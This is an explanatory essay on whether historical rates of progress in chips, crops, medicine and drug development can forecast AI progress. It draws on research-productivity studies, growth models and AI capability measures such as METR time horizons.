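# Are historical rates of technological progress a good guide to the pace of AI progress?

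## The question and how progress is measured

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often draw on historical rates of progress in fields with longer records, such as medicine, aviation, electrical engineering and computer chips, because the large language models that now write text and computer code date only from the late 2010s. Forecasters reach opposite conclusions about what those records imply for AI.

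One answer is that technology advanced quickly over the last century, so AI can too. Max Roser reasons this way in Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023). The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, for less than a minute, and people landed on the Moon 66 years later, so many people saw both. Roser infers that he will probably live to see technologies he cannot imagine today. He expects AI to matter most, because intelligence is the main driver of innovation. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects everything that another hundred years of progress at the last century's rate would bring, up to 2125, to arrive within ten years. It uses the historical rate only to define this amount of progress, and bases the tenfold speedup on a separate claim, that AI will do much of the research.

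The other answer is that AI progress will slow because the easy discoveries are made first. According to From the New World's *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing*, every research field in history has reached a point where useful discoveries became harder to find. The essay puts the chance of AI escaping this pattern through explosive self-improvement at far less than 0.01%. It also argues that AI's ability to speed up AI research doesn't make it special. Microscopes and particle accelerators made research in their own fields more efficient, and companies reinvest their earnings to improve themselves, yet neither those fields nor those companies grew without limit.

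This is an argument from a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Its strength depends on how many independent cases the class contains and how closely they resemble the new one. Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next case will break a pattern that has held *n* times. Getting below 0.01% by counting alone would therefore take about ten thousand independent research fields, all comparable to AI, and the essay names only a handful. Its general point may still be right, but its estimate is much too confident, and the essay also advises readers to defer to current and future evidence.

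The two arguments also use different definitions of progress. Roser looks at the time between landmark inventions, and From the New World looks at how much a given amount of research yields. A field can do well by Roser's standard and badly by the other over the same decades.

### Rates, effort and productivity

A rate of progress is the change in a chosen measure of a technology over a period of time. Growth is linear if the measure rises by the same amount each year and exponential if it rises by the same percentage. In exponential growth, the yearly gains get larger because each one builds on all the earlier ones. A measure that grows 10% a year has a doubling time of about 7.3 years, meaning it takes that long to double. The same growth can be written as different percentages, depending on how it is compounded. For example, the number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about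 every two years. Economists usually write this as 35% a year, compounded continuously, which is equivalent to 41% compounded once a year.

Research effort is what goes into research: people, and in AI also the computing power that experiments use. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate it for many fields by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers that the money could hire. Research productivity is the percentage improvement in a technology per unit of research effort. It follows that

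rate of improvement = research productivity × research effort.

This equation is always true because research productivity is defined as the ratio of the other two terms. It is useful for separating two ways to get the same steady rate of progress. Either research effort and productivity both stay constant, or effort rises while productivity falls. Falling productivity is called diminishing returns to research, meaning that each further percentage improvement takes more research effort than the last.

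Suppose two hypothetical fields, pumps and lenses, both improve by 10% a year for thirty years. Pumps have 100 researchers throughout, while lenses start with 100 and double that number every decade, reaching 800. A plot of quality alone would show two identical curves. But by the end, annual progress per hundred researchers is still 10% in pumps and has fallen to 1.25% in lenses.

Now suppose that both staffs stay the same size from year 30 on, and that a lens researcher's yield depends on how good lenses already are, an assumption formalized in economists' growth models. In each past decade, lenses became 2.6 times better and the yield per researcher halved, so we assume that each further 2.6-fold improvement halves the yield again.

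| Year | Pumps: staff | Pumps: yearly improvement | Lenses: staff | Lenses: yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 100 | 10% |
| 30 (freeze) | 100 | 10% | 800 | 10% |
| 40 | 100 | 10% | 800 | 5.8% |
| 50 | 100 | 10% | 800 | 4.1% |
| 60 | 100 | 10% | 800 | 3.1% |

In the thirty years after the freeze, pumps became about 17 times better and lenses less than 5 times better. Both had improved at the same rate before the freeze, so a forecaster who extrapolated that rate would have been right about pumps but would have greatly overestimated the progress in lenses.

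This result assumes that lenses needed the extra people to keep improving at the same rate. If the newcomers contributed nothing, freezing their number would not have slowed progress, yet the history of staff and quality would look the same. Even with falling productivity, lenses keep improving at 10% a year as long as the field's staff keeps doubling every decade. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the economics of growth, makes the general point that ideas do get harder to find, but that this alone does not imply stagnation. Real fields can follow the same pattern as lenses. Chip density grew at a remarkably steady rate for nearly half a century, while the number of researchers behind each doubling rose more than eighteenfold, by Bloom and colleagues' count. Chips are therefore an example of both rapid progress and diminishing returns.

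### The choice of unit

Whether a field is speeding up or slowing down can depend on the unit. Life expectancy is the clearest case, because it tends to grow linearly. Bloom and colleagues report that American life expectancy at birth rose by about 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the twentieth century and by about 1.8 years per decade from 1950 on, with no sign of a further slowdown as of 2017. They also cite a longer, steadier series, in which female life expectancy in whichever country led the world rose by 2.4 years per decade from 1840. That growth is constant in years but slows as a percentage, since 2.4 years is 5% of a life expectancy of 48 and only 3% of one of 80.

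The same medical progress also looks different when measured by death rates. Under the Gompertz law, an old actuarial regularity, an adult's risk of dying doubles with roughly every eight years of age. Treatments that halve the risk at every age therefore give each adult the risk of someone about eight years younger and add about eight years of life. Halving the risk again adds about another eight years. A steady percentage fall in death rates, which is exponential progress, thus produces a linear gain in years of life.

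Prices behave in the opposite way to life expectancy. Suppose a $100 product gets 10% cheaper each year. Its price drops by $10 in the first year and by less than $4 in the tenth, so progress seems to dwindle on a chart in dollars, even though the percentage fall is constant. A chart of how much of the product $100 buys would curve upward.

Measures of research productivity also depend on a choice of unit. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth, and they admit that this is a convenience. They write that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark at all. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it matters less for forecasting, because people who extrapolate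 AI trends usually extrapolate exponential ones, and those forecasts depend on the effort needed to sustain a percentage rate.

AI progress has no agreed unit of measurement, and most discussion relies on two measures. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single number. Models earn a higher score by doing better on harder benchmarks, and Epoch AI estimates difficulty using a statistical method from educational testing. It set the scale arbitrarily by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5.

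The other measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. The evaluation organisation METR devised the measure. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon expresses how difficult a task is, and that a common mistake is to read it as how long the AI works on the task. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

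The same progress can look linear on the index and exponential when measured by time horizon. When the index was new, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. Four successive models that scored 130, 135, 140 and 145 would therefore form a straight line on the index. If the first had a time horizon of one hour, the others would have horizons of about two, four and eight hours, which form an exponential curve. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, calls the two graphs essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis.

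Lewis thinks neither axis deserves much trust. He points out that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. Taken at face value, this means one version update added more capability than the entire earlier history of AI. He suspects the trend is exponential partly because the time a human needs grows exponentially as tasks get harder, so steady progress through harder tasks appears as exponential growth in hours. In reply to a related question, METR says an exponential fits its data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line does. That is a good reason to extrapolate the time horizon exponentially, but it doesn't show that hours are the right unit for capability, which is what Lewis doubts.

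Epoch AI holds that, in theory, a 10-point jump on the ECI should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though it grants that other things people care about need not rise in step with the index. Lewis objects that these equal steps come from the statistical model, because their size depends on the shape it assumes for the curve linking capability to test scores. The data can support the claim that one AI model is better than another, but they are much weaker evidence of how much better. This seems right, and it means a straight line on the index is weak evidence that "true" capability is growing linearly.

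Measuring research productivity requires percentages, which need a true zero, and the ECI does not have one. The step from 130 to 150 looks like a 15% improvement, but the same step would look like 67% if Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50 as its anchors. Comparing AI with crops or chips therefore requires another quantity. One candidate is algorithmic efficiency, which means how little computation an AI system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. It has a true zero, so its multiples are meaningful, though Lewis cautions that a model that is ten times more efficient is not necessarily ten times more capable.

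### Capability and adoption

The dispute over AI's pace is about capability, meaning what the best systems can do and how quickly that changes. Adoption is a separate process, in which people and firms take up a technology and reorganise their work around it, and it can move at a very different speed.

METR explains that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's working day, because the test tasks suit someone with little prior context, such as a new hire, are tidier than most paid work, and cover few occupations. METR (2026) adds that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also does not double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix.

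In Lewis's example from software, the time horizon climbed from about one hour to about five over 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of working programmers found effects on productivity ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats. He offers several possible reasons. Programmers may have taken the early benefit as less unpleasant work instead of more output, or the models may have been good enough for some time before products and habits caught up. He still regards economic measures as the least bad summary of AI's progress, since they bear on what people care about. But they measure effects on the economy, and employment can stay flat while AI capability grows rapidly.

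Historical evidence often mixes capability with adoption. The Moon landing was a feat of capability that hardly anyone has repeated. Our World in Data is describing adoption when it observes that technologies people could not imagine in their youth became common later in their lives. Bloom and colleagues measure crop research by the yields American farms achieved, so a better seed counts only once farmers plant it. Their economy-wide measure, the growth of output beyond what extra labour and capital explain, depends even more on adoption. A slowdown in such a measure could come from slower research progress or slower adoption, and only the former bears directly on how fast AI capability will grow.

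## Why research yields less as a field advances

The lens makers kept up their pace only by hiring, because each researcher's yield fell as lenses got better. Economists describe this pattern with the semi-endogenous growth model, an early version of which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In this model research causes growth, but the long-run rate of growth depends on how fast research effort itself grows. The core is one equation:

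growth rate of *A* = δ · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β)

*A* is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and *R* is research effort. δ (delta) is a constant that converts effort into growth, and its size depends on the units of *A* and *R*. λ (lambda) accounts for duplication, the loss when many researchers work in parallel on overlapping problems. At λ = 1 there is no loss, so doubling the effort doubles the pace. At λ = 0.75, doubling the effort multiplies the pace by only 1.7.

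β (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder as the technology improves. Each time *A* doubles, the growth that a given effort produces shrinks by a factor of 2^β. With β = 1 it halves, with β = 3 it falls to an eighth, and with β = 0.2 it loses only 13%. With β = 0 it does not shrink at all, so a constant staff produces constant percentage growth forever, as in the pump industry. Many growth models assume exactly this, and Bloom and colleagues set out to test the assumption.

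Suppose now that effort grows at a constant rate g_R and technology at a constant rate g_A. The term *R*^λ then rises at a rate of λ · g_R a year, while *A*^(−β) falls at a rate of β · g_A a year. Growth can only stay steady if these two changes cancel, so λ · g_R = β · g_A, and therefore

g_A = (λ/β) · g_R.

The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter, r. It is the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, the total so far. Once effort has grown at a steady rate for long enough, the cumulative total grows at that rate too. Every decade, lens makers doubled their staff and lenses became 2.6 times better, which is about 1.4 doublings, so r was about 1.4.

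The model also explains why the lens field slowed after the hiring freeze but didn't stop. A staff of constant size keeps adding to cumulative effort, but each doubling of that effort takes about twice as long as the one before.

### Measured returns, field by field

Dividing research spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues do, has two advantages over adjusting it for ordinary inflation. Researchers' pay rises as the economy gets richer, so spending adjusted only for inflation would grow even if the number of researchers stayed the same. And if a field has to hire less able people as it expands, their lower pay gives them less weight in the total.

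For chips, the data cover the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. Research effort rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, or about 6.7% a year, while transistor density grew about 35% a year. Effort therefore doubled about 4.2 times and density about 21 times, which gives r ≈ 5.

This estimate depends on which research is counted. Bloom and colleagues also tried narrower and broader definitions of chip research. Effort rose between 8-fold and 26-fold under these definitions, so r would be between 4.6 and 7. A reanalysis on the blog Nintil covered only the chip manufacturer TSMC and the equipment suppliers, leaving out firms that design chips. Effort by this count rose about 8-fold from 1995 to 2015, whether corrected for wages or consumer prices. Density doubled about ten times over that period, which implies an r of about 3.3. Research productivity fell under every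 definition, but r could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 7.

For the whole US economy, the measure of technology is total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital do not explain. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity, which is growth in total factor productivity per unit of research effort, has fallen by a factor of 41. The rise in effort accounts for most of that fall, and slower productivity growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

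An economy-wide figure could mislead if researchers were spreading over more products while the number working on each stayed constant, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at single products. Average US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. From 1969 to 2009, research on better corn seed grew 23-fold, and research productivity in corn fell by a factor of 52. When research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, research grew about 5-fold and productivity fell by a factor of about 12. In cotton, by contrast, research by this broader count grew only 1.7-fold, and research productivity rose. According to *Micro and macro evidence on the productivity of R&D over time*, a review of this literature by New Things Under the Sun, cotton and wheat both had long periods in which roughly constant research sustained constant growth in yields.

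Bloom and colleagues measured research effort in medicine by the number of publications and clinical trials, because spending on a single disease is hard to isolate. In 1985, more than 8 years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each clinical trial on cancer. By 2006, the figure was just over 1. For breast cancer, it fell from about 16 to less than 1. Both figures had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research in a field can yield more for a time before its yield falls. In drug development, effort grew 9-fold from 1970 to 2014, while the number of new drugs American regulators approved each year showed little trend.

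The study also covers publicly traded US firms from 1980 on. On average, a firm needed about 15 times as many researchers as thirty years earlier to sustain the same growth in revenue. This is weaker evidence than the case studies, because sales rise and fall for many reasons besides research, and the main sample leaves out any decade in which a firm shrank. But research productivity also declines under a looser version of that rule, and according to Nintil, a 2020 follow-up using the same method found a decline among German and Chinese firms too.

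The 2017 working paper gives β for every field where progress is measured as a percentage growth rate, so medicine is excluded. It assumes λ = 1, so r in the last column is 1 divided by β. Where a crop has two values, the first counts only seed research and the second also includes crop protection research.

| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
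| Firms, by market value | −9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Firms, by sales | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Firms, by sales per worker | −4.5% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Firms, by employment | −14.5% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Whole US economy | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Cotton | −3.4% / +1.3% | 2.5 / −0.9 | 0.4 / none |
| Wheat | −6.1% / −3.3% | 6.8 / 3.7 | 0.15 / 0.27 |
| Soybeans | −7.3% / −4.4% | 6.3 / 3.8 | 0.16 / 0.26 |
| Corn | −9.9% / −6.2% | 7.2 / 4.5 | 0.14 / 0.22 |

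With an r of 5, a 15% increase in cumulative effort doubles chip density. Doubling the productivity of the whole economy requires cumulative effort to grow about tenfold. If effort in both grew by 4% a year indefinitely, chip density would double every three and a half years and economy-wide productivity about every 58 years.

Research productivity nevertheless fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole. In a field that grows steadily, research productivity falls at the same rate as effort rises, so its decline reflects how fast the field has been hiring and is a poor measure of how hard the work has become. Bloom and colleagues suggest that chip research expanded so quickly because demand for better chips was strong enough to make the extra effort worthwhile. Without knowing r, we can't tell from an 18-fold fall in a field's research productivity whether its prospects are good or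 bad.

The value of r depends on the unit of progress, which weakens comparisons between fields. If the usefulness of a chip grew only with the square root of its transistor count, r for usefulness would be about 2.5, half of r for density. Differences in unit could explain part of the gap between chips and the economy, though a gap of about seventeenfold is a lot to explain this way. Because r varies so much between fields, its value for AI has to be estimated from AI's own record rather than from research in general.

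### Why the yield falls

Research yields less as a field advances partly because researchers find the easiest ideas first. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) describe two opposite effects of accumulated knowledge. Earlier discoveries can help researchers make later ones (economists call this "standing on the shoulders of giants"), but they can also leave fewer ideas to find ("fishing out"). The value of β captures only the net effect.

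Research can yield less over time even if nobody deliberately picks the easy ideas first. Suppose researchers test designs at random, and only a design better than all previous ones counts as progress. The hundredth design has a 1 in 100 chance of setting a record, and the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance. On average, the first ten designs produce about three records, the first hundred about five, and the first thousand about seven and a half. Records therefore arrive at a steady pace only if the total number of designs tested grows exponentially. In this simple model, r depends on how much each record improves on the last. It would be about 0.1 if a typical record improved performance by 10%, and about 1.1 if a typical record tripled it.

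Nintil objects that tools improve as well. The particle accelerators at CERN are far more complex than Marie Curie's laboratory, but physicists today also have computers and better materials to build them with. Nintil has no explanation for why the difficulty of the next step should grow faster than the capacity of the tools. The growth model doesn't explain it either, since it allows β to be zero or negative, and we know only from observation that β is positive in nearly every field. In the design-testing example, better tools would let each researcher test more designs, which could completely offset the falling odds if the tools improved fast enough.

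Duplication is a different kind of loss, because it depends on how many people are working at once and would occur even in a new field. If λ is 0.75, a thousand researchers working for one year get only a little over half as much done as a hundred working for ten years, even if the problems get no harder. Bloom and colleagues note that economists have not agreed on a value for λ, and that it could even exceed 1 if researchers benefit enough from working alongside each other. When they reran their calculations with λ = 0.75, research productivity in chips fell by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%.

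This correction barely changes r, because a lower λ also lowers the estimate of β. Steady historical growth therefore gives a good estimate of r but almost no information about λ alone. This makes it hard to forecast the effect of a sudden surge in research effort, which depends on λ. If effort rose tenfold overnight, the pace of progress would at first rise tenfold with λ = 1 but only 5.6-fold with λ = 0.75. Bloom and colleagues expect more duplication in a sudden expansion than in a gradual one, so forecasts based on the long-run record could overestimate how productive a surge would be.

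Newcomers also have more to learn as a field advances. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth model) calls this the burden of knowledge and argues that it leaves researchers less time for discovery. Bloom and colleagues cite his 2009 finding that inventors had become older when they first patented and that research teams had grown. The lost time alone is small next to the declines in the table. An inventor who starts at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses an eighth of a forty-year career. Larger teams could reduce output per researcher more, if a problem that one person used to solve now needs five specialists. The burden of knowledge also depends on every human starting from nothing. A trained AI model can be copied with everything it has learned, so this part of the decline may apply only weakly to AI.

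### Objections to the finding

DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, objects that percentage growth is the wrong benchmark. He was responding to an earlier draft of the paper, which reported that doubling chip density took 25 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. By his count, chips had become about 32 million times denser since then. He was not surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million took 25 times as many people as going from one to two once did. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Nintil quotes, goes further and argues that we should by default expect exponentially growing inputs to produce constant progress in science.

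DeLong's count of doublings is somewhat high, since a doubling every two years gives about 21 by 2014, a roughly three-millionfold rise. But he is right about chips, because the number of transistors that each researcher's work adds to a chip has grown enormously. Chip research has become harder only in the sense that a given percentage increase takes more work.

The same defence fails for the economy and for corn. In the growth model without duplication, the absolute gain per researcher is proportional to *A*^(1−β), so it rises over time if β is below 1 and falls if β is above 1. It therefore rises for chips, where β is 0.2, and falls for the economy, where β is 3.4. The economy's productivity grew about threefold while its research productivity fell by a factor of 41, so even the absolute gain per researcher fell more than tenfold. For corn it fell at least sixfold. DeLong's objection does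 not change r in any field.

A different criticism is that ideas have stayed about as easy to find, while the average researcher has become less able. Ekerdt and Wu show that the share of the American labour force employed in research has tripled since the 1960s. They infer ability mainly from earnings. People who leave research for other graduate jobs earn less than the researchers who stay, which suggests that the researchers closest to leaving are less able than average. They estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mostly because many more people went to college.

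Bloom and colleagues should already correct for this, since they give less weight to researchers who earn less. But they measure researchers' pay against the average pay of male college graduates. If the average graduate has also become less able, that average is lower than it would otherwise be, and the count of effective researchers comes out too high. They acknowledge the problem in a footnote and report similar results when they use GDP per person instead of graduates' pay.

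If Ekerdt and Wu are right, part of the historical decline will end once the share of people in research stops rising. They calculate that long-run growth would then be 1.85 times as fast as standard estimates imply, or half a percentage point a year higher. Multiplying by 1.85 would raise the economy's r in the table above from about 0.3 to about 0.55. That is a substantial change for forecasts of living standards in the next century, but cumulative research effort would still have to more than triple for each doubling of productivity.

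Two recent studies of American firms reject the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. One of them, *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025), uses census data on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and finds that an extra dollar of research raised a firm's productivity by much more at the end of that period than at the beginning. Ando and colleagues argue that growth in the economy as a whole didn't speed up because rivals' research had become more effective too. New products now make competitors' products obsolete sooner, which slows the accumulation of R&D capital.

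Society can get less from each researcher even when the supply of ideas is not running out. Suppose a firm spends heavily to make a product 10% better than its last one, when a rival already sells one that is 8% better. The firm's return looks excellent, but the best available product has improved by only about 2%, and that is the figure that matters for predicting how good the best chip or AI model will be. Bloom and colleagues mention a related possibility, that established firms have moved towards "defensive" research that protects their market position. Either possibility would change the explanation for the decline in research returns more than the forecast, and would matter mainly for whether policy could reverse that decline.

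Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object to how earlier work infers ideas from output. The standard calculation treats falling growth per researcher as a sign that researchers are finding fewer ideas, but regulation or market structure could also be stopping good ideas from raising output. To separate finding ideas from turning them into growth, they use patents as a direct measure of ideas, for all US firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research rose. A firm that increased its research spending by 10% gained about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and almost 5% more in the 2010s. The link between a firm's patents and its later productivity growth held steady, while the growth that patents do not explain fell.

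Patents are an imperfect count of ideas. New Things Under the Sun warns that inventors have become more inclined to patent their inventions, and that a small share of patents accounts for most of the value. Fort and colleagues answer the worry about quality well. They find similar increases in heavily cited and "breakthrough" patents, and they argue that if patents had become lower in quality, their link with growth would have weakened. They concede that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth and may have become harder to find.

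Even if patents measured ideas perfectly, the two studies would conflict less than their titles suggest. Fort and colleagues count new ideas per dollar, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher. Suppose a field has 100 ideas, and 10 researchers find 10 more in a year. Later it has 1,000 ideas, and 30 researchers find 60 more in a year. Each researcher now finds twice as many ideas, but the stock of ideas grows by 6% instead of 10%, and growth per researcher falls from 1% to 0.2%. Rising patents per dollar are therefore compatible with a positive β, as long as it is below 1. They do conflict with the much higher β of 3.4 for the whole economy, unless patents miss something important.

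If Fort and colleagues are right, the economy's r of 0.3 partly reflects obstacles between a firm's ideas and the nation's output, which makes it a poor guide to how research advances any single technology. Their argument doesn't apply to the chip result, because the measure of progress there is the number of transistors on a chip, which doesn't depend on how ideas turn into national output. AI capability is similar in this respect, since researchers measure it by testing the systems directly. The economy-wide figure is therefore the least relevant estimate for forecasters to cite as evidence that AI must slow down.

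## Medicine and spaceflight: why fast progress slowed

Medicine and spaceflight are among the best-known examples of rapid progress, and both slowed in the second half of the twentieth century. American life expectancy rose about half as fast after 1950 as before, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. They slowed for different reasons, only some of which could apply to AI.

### Life expectancy and the deaths of children

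According to *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings*, American life expectancy at birth rose from about 45 years in 1900 to over 77 today. Much of the early gain came from keeping children alive. In 1915, about 100 of every 1,000 American newborns died before their first birthday. That number fell to 47 by 1940, 29 by 1950 and 7 by 2000, and it is now between 5 and 6.

Cleaner water, sewers and safer milk reduced the intestinal infections that killed many infants. Vaccines protected children from diphtheria and whooping cough, and later from polio and measles. Antibiotics made pneumonia and infected wounds treatable. Infant deaths had halved by 1940, before doctors had penicillin, so antibiotics can explain only the later part of the fall. The earlier part owed a lot to cities putting existing knowledge to use. Scientists had known since the nineteenth century that germs spread through water, but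 cities took decades to build the filters and sewers.

Saving infants raises life expectancy so much because each one gains a whole lifetime. If a saved infant lives for 75 years, cutting deaths from 100 to 7 per 1,000 births adds 0.093 × 75, or about seven years, to life expectancy at birth. That is roughly a third of the American gain between 1915 and 2000. Saving every infant who now dies would add only about five months. If doctors kept halving infant mortality at a steady rate, their progress would be exponential, but each halving would add half as much to life expectancy as the one before. Going from 100 deaths to 50 added almost four years, while going from 6 to 3 would add less than three months.

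Life expectancy at older ages rose faster after 1950, while gains in life expectancy at birth slowed. A 65-year-old American could expect to live about 12 more years in 1900, 14 in 1950 and almost 18 in 2000. The slowdown in life expectancy at birth therefore came largely from running out of early deaths to prevent, and is poor evidence that medicine as a whole was advancing more slowly. Bloom and colleagues found that the life-years saved per clinical trial fell in the long run, however, so these gains did take more research to achieve.

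More recently, gains in life expectancy have slowed, and infant mortality can't fully explain the slowdown. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, Olshansky and colleagues (2024) studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States. They found that improvements in life expectancy had slowed overall since 1990. They consider it unlikely that more than 15% of women or 5% of men will live to 100 unless medicine can slow ageing itself.

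One reason is that old people face many deadly diseases at once. Someone who survives cancer at 80 is still at risk of heart disease, stroke and dementia. Demographers commonly estimate that curing every cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy. The Gompertz law implies that adding eight years requires halving the overall risk of death.

The American figures look even worse. *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings* puts the growth of life expectancy at about 0.3% a year fifty years ago and about 0.05% recently, a drop from just over two years per decade to less than half a year. It concludes that Americans may need more than 200 years to reach a life expectancy of 100, though at 0.05% a year it would take about 500. But drug overdoses and COVID-19 held down American life expectancy in recent years, and neither shows that medical research has stopped working. The study by Olshansky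 and colleagues is better evidence, because its data end before the pandemic and come mostly from countries without an overdose crisis on the American scale.

Researchers who expect much longer lives want medicine to slow ageing itself. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, accepts that the maximum human lifespan is not increasing, but argues that doctors have so far treated diseases one at a time, whereas drugs and diets that slow ageing in animals postpone many diseases together and extend the maximum lifespan. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* points to a surge of research on the biology of ageing, which grew rapidly after scientists nearly doubled a worm's lifespan by silencing a single gene.

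This is compatible with what Olshansky and colleagues found, since they make an exception for treatments that slow ageing. The disagreement is over whether such treatments will arrive, and a trend that reflects the results of treating separate diseases can't settle that. In *Escape Velocity*, De Grey (2004) argued that a modest success in extending life could soon lead to far larger ones. But more than twenty years later, no drug has shown even that modest success in people.

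### Eroom's law

Drug development has one of the clearest records of falling returns. In 2012, the financial analyst Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research and development, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards. Moore's law is the doubling of transistor counts on chips every two years.

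These halvings amount to a hundredfold fall over sixty years. Scannell notes in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that approvals fluctuated between about 20 and 30 a year until 2010, while the cost of each one climbed. By then, a new drug took an average of $2.17 billion in research spending, including the cost of failures, according to Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*. The blog extends the trend to 2329, when a single drug would cost more than the world's output, and rightly calls this extrapolation ludicrous.

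The hundredfold figure overstates how much more research each drug takes, because it ignores researchers' rising pay. Eroom's law implies that drugs per dollar fell more than twentyfold between 1970 and 2010 alone. Over roughly the same period, Bloom and colleagues found a ninefold rise in effort after correcting for pay. The size of the decline depends a good deal on how effort is counted, but it is large either way.

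Scannell and colleagues proposed four causes of the slowdown, which Scannell revisits in Lubroth's interview, *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*. One, which they called the "better than the Beatles" problem, is that a new drug has to compete with every good drug that already exists, much as a new band would struggle if everyone could play the Beatles' records for almost nothing. When a patent expires, generic copies often settle at around 10% of the original price. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90% today. Companies therefore have little reason to look for another antidepressant or blood pressure pill, even if they have plenty of ideas for one, so they turn to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has mostly failed.

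Another cause is the "cautious regulator". In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress tightened the rules for approving drugs. Later scandals led to further requirements, which regulators rarely relaxed. Scannell now thinks the name blames regulators too much, because their caution reflects what the public expects. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s often treated patients as experimental material. This may have been a very productive way to find drugs, but few people would want to return to it.

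The third cause, "throw money at it", is companies' habit of answering every problem with more staff and money. They could afford this because drug research earned unusually high returns from at least the 1960s until about 2000. Some of the extra spending may have bought very little, in which case the fall in drugs per dollar exaggerates how much harder drugs have become to find. The habit has probably weakened as returns have dropped. In the early 1960s, the industry's profits were about twice its research spending, but today it spends more on research than it earns in profit.

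The last cause Scannell and colleagues named was the "basic research–brute force bias", in which companies overestimated how much they would gain from molecular biology and from machines that test huge numbers of chemicals. These tools let companies try far more candidates, but the share of drugs that succeeded in human trials stayed flat for fifty years.

Scannell's later work explains why the tools helped so little. The most important factor is how well a laboratory test predicts a drug's effect in patients, which he calls predictive validity. Suppose candidates' test scores correlate at 0.2 with their benefit to patients, and both follow a bell curve. If a company tests 100 candidates, the one with the best score will on average be about 0.50 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) better than a typical candidate. Testing 10,000 candidates raises this to 0.77. Improving the correlation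 to 0.3 while still testing only 100 candidates raises it to 0.75, nearly the same gain as from testing a hundred times as many.

The best tests also fall out of use once they have led to good drugs. Animal tests for bacterial infection and high blood pressure predicted human results well, so companies used them to find excellent drugs. Those drugs later became cheap generics, which ended most of the commercial interest in those diseases. The diseases that still attract research are the ones with poor tests. This is a form of "fishing out" in which good tests for diseases that are still profitable to treat have become scarce. Scannell sees no shortage of possible chemicals or biological targets.

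### Cheap genomes and expensive drugs

The cost of reading DNA, by contrast, fell. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. The cost fell more than 180,000-fold, halving roughly every fourteen months, which is considerably faster than Moore's law. More than half of these halvings came between late 2007 and late 2011, after laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once.

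Cheaper sequencing didn't make drugs cheaper to develop, because sequencing was never the main expense. *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an article in the investor's newsletter The Century of Biology, cites a 2024 report for the US health department which estimated that research before human trials makes up 7% of out-of-pocket spending on a new drug, so making all of it free would save only that much. The clinical phases make up about 68%. Economists call a step like human trials a bottleneck, because it limits the whole process however fast the other steps become.

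Trials have become more expensive. *The Century of Biology* quotes George Yancopoulos, a co-founder of the drug company Regeneron, who says a trial cost $10,000 per patient when the company started in 1988 and can now cost as much as $500,000 per patient. Most of this money is spent on drugs that fail. According to *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, only about 10% of drugs that enter trials win approval, and bringing a drug to market takes 10 to 15 years.

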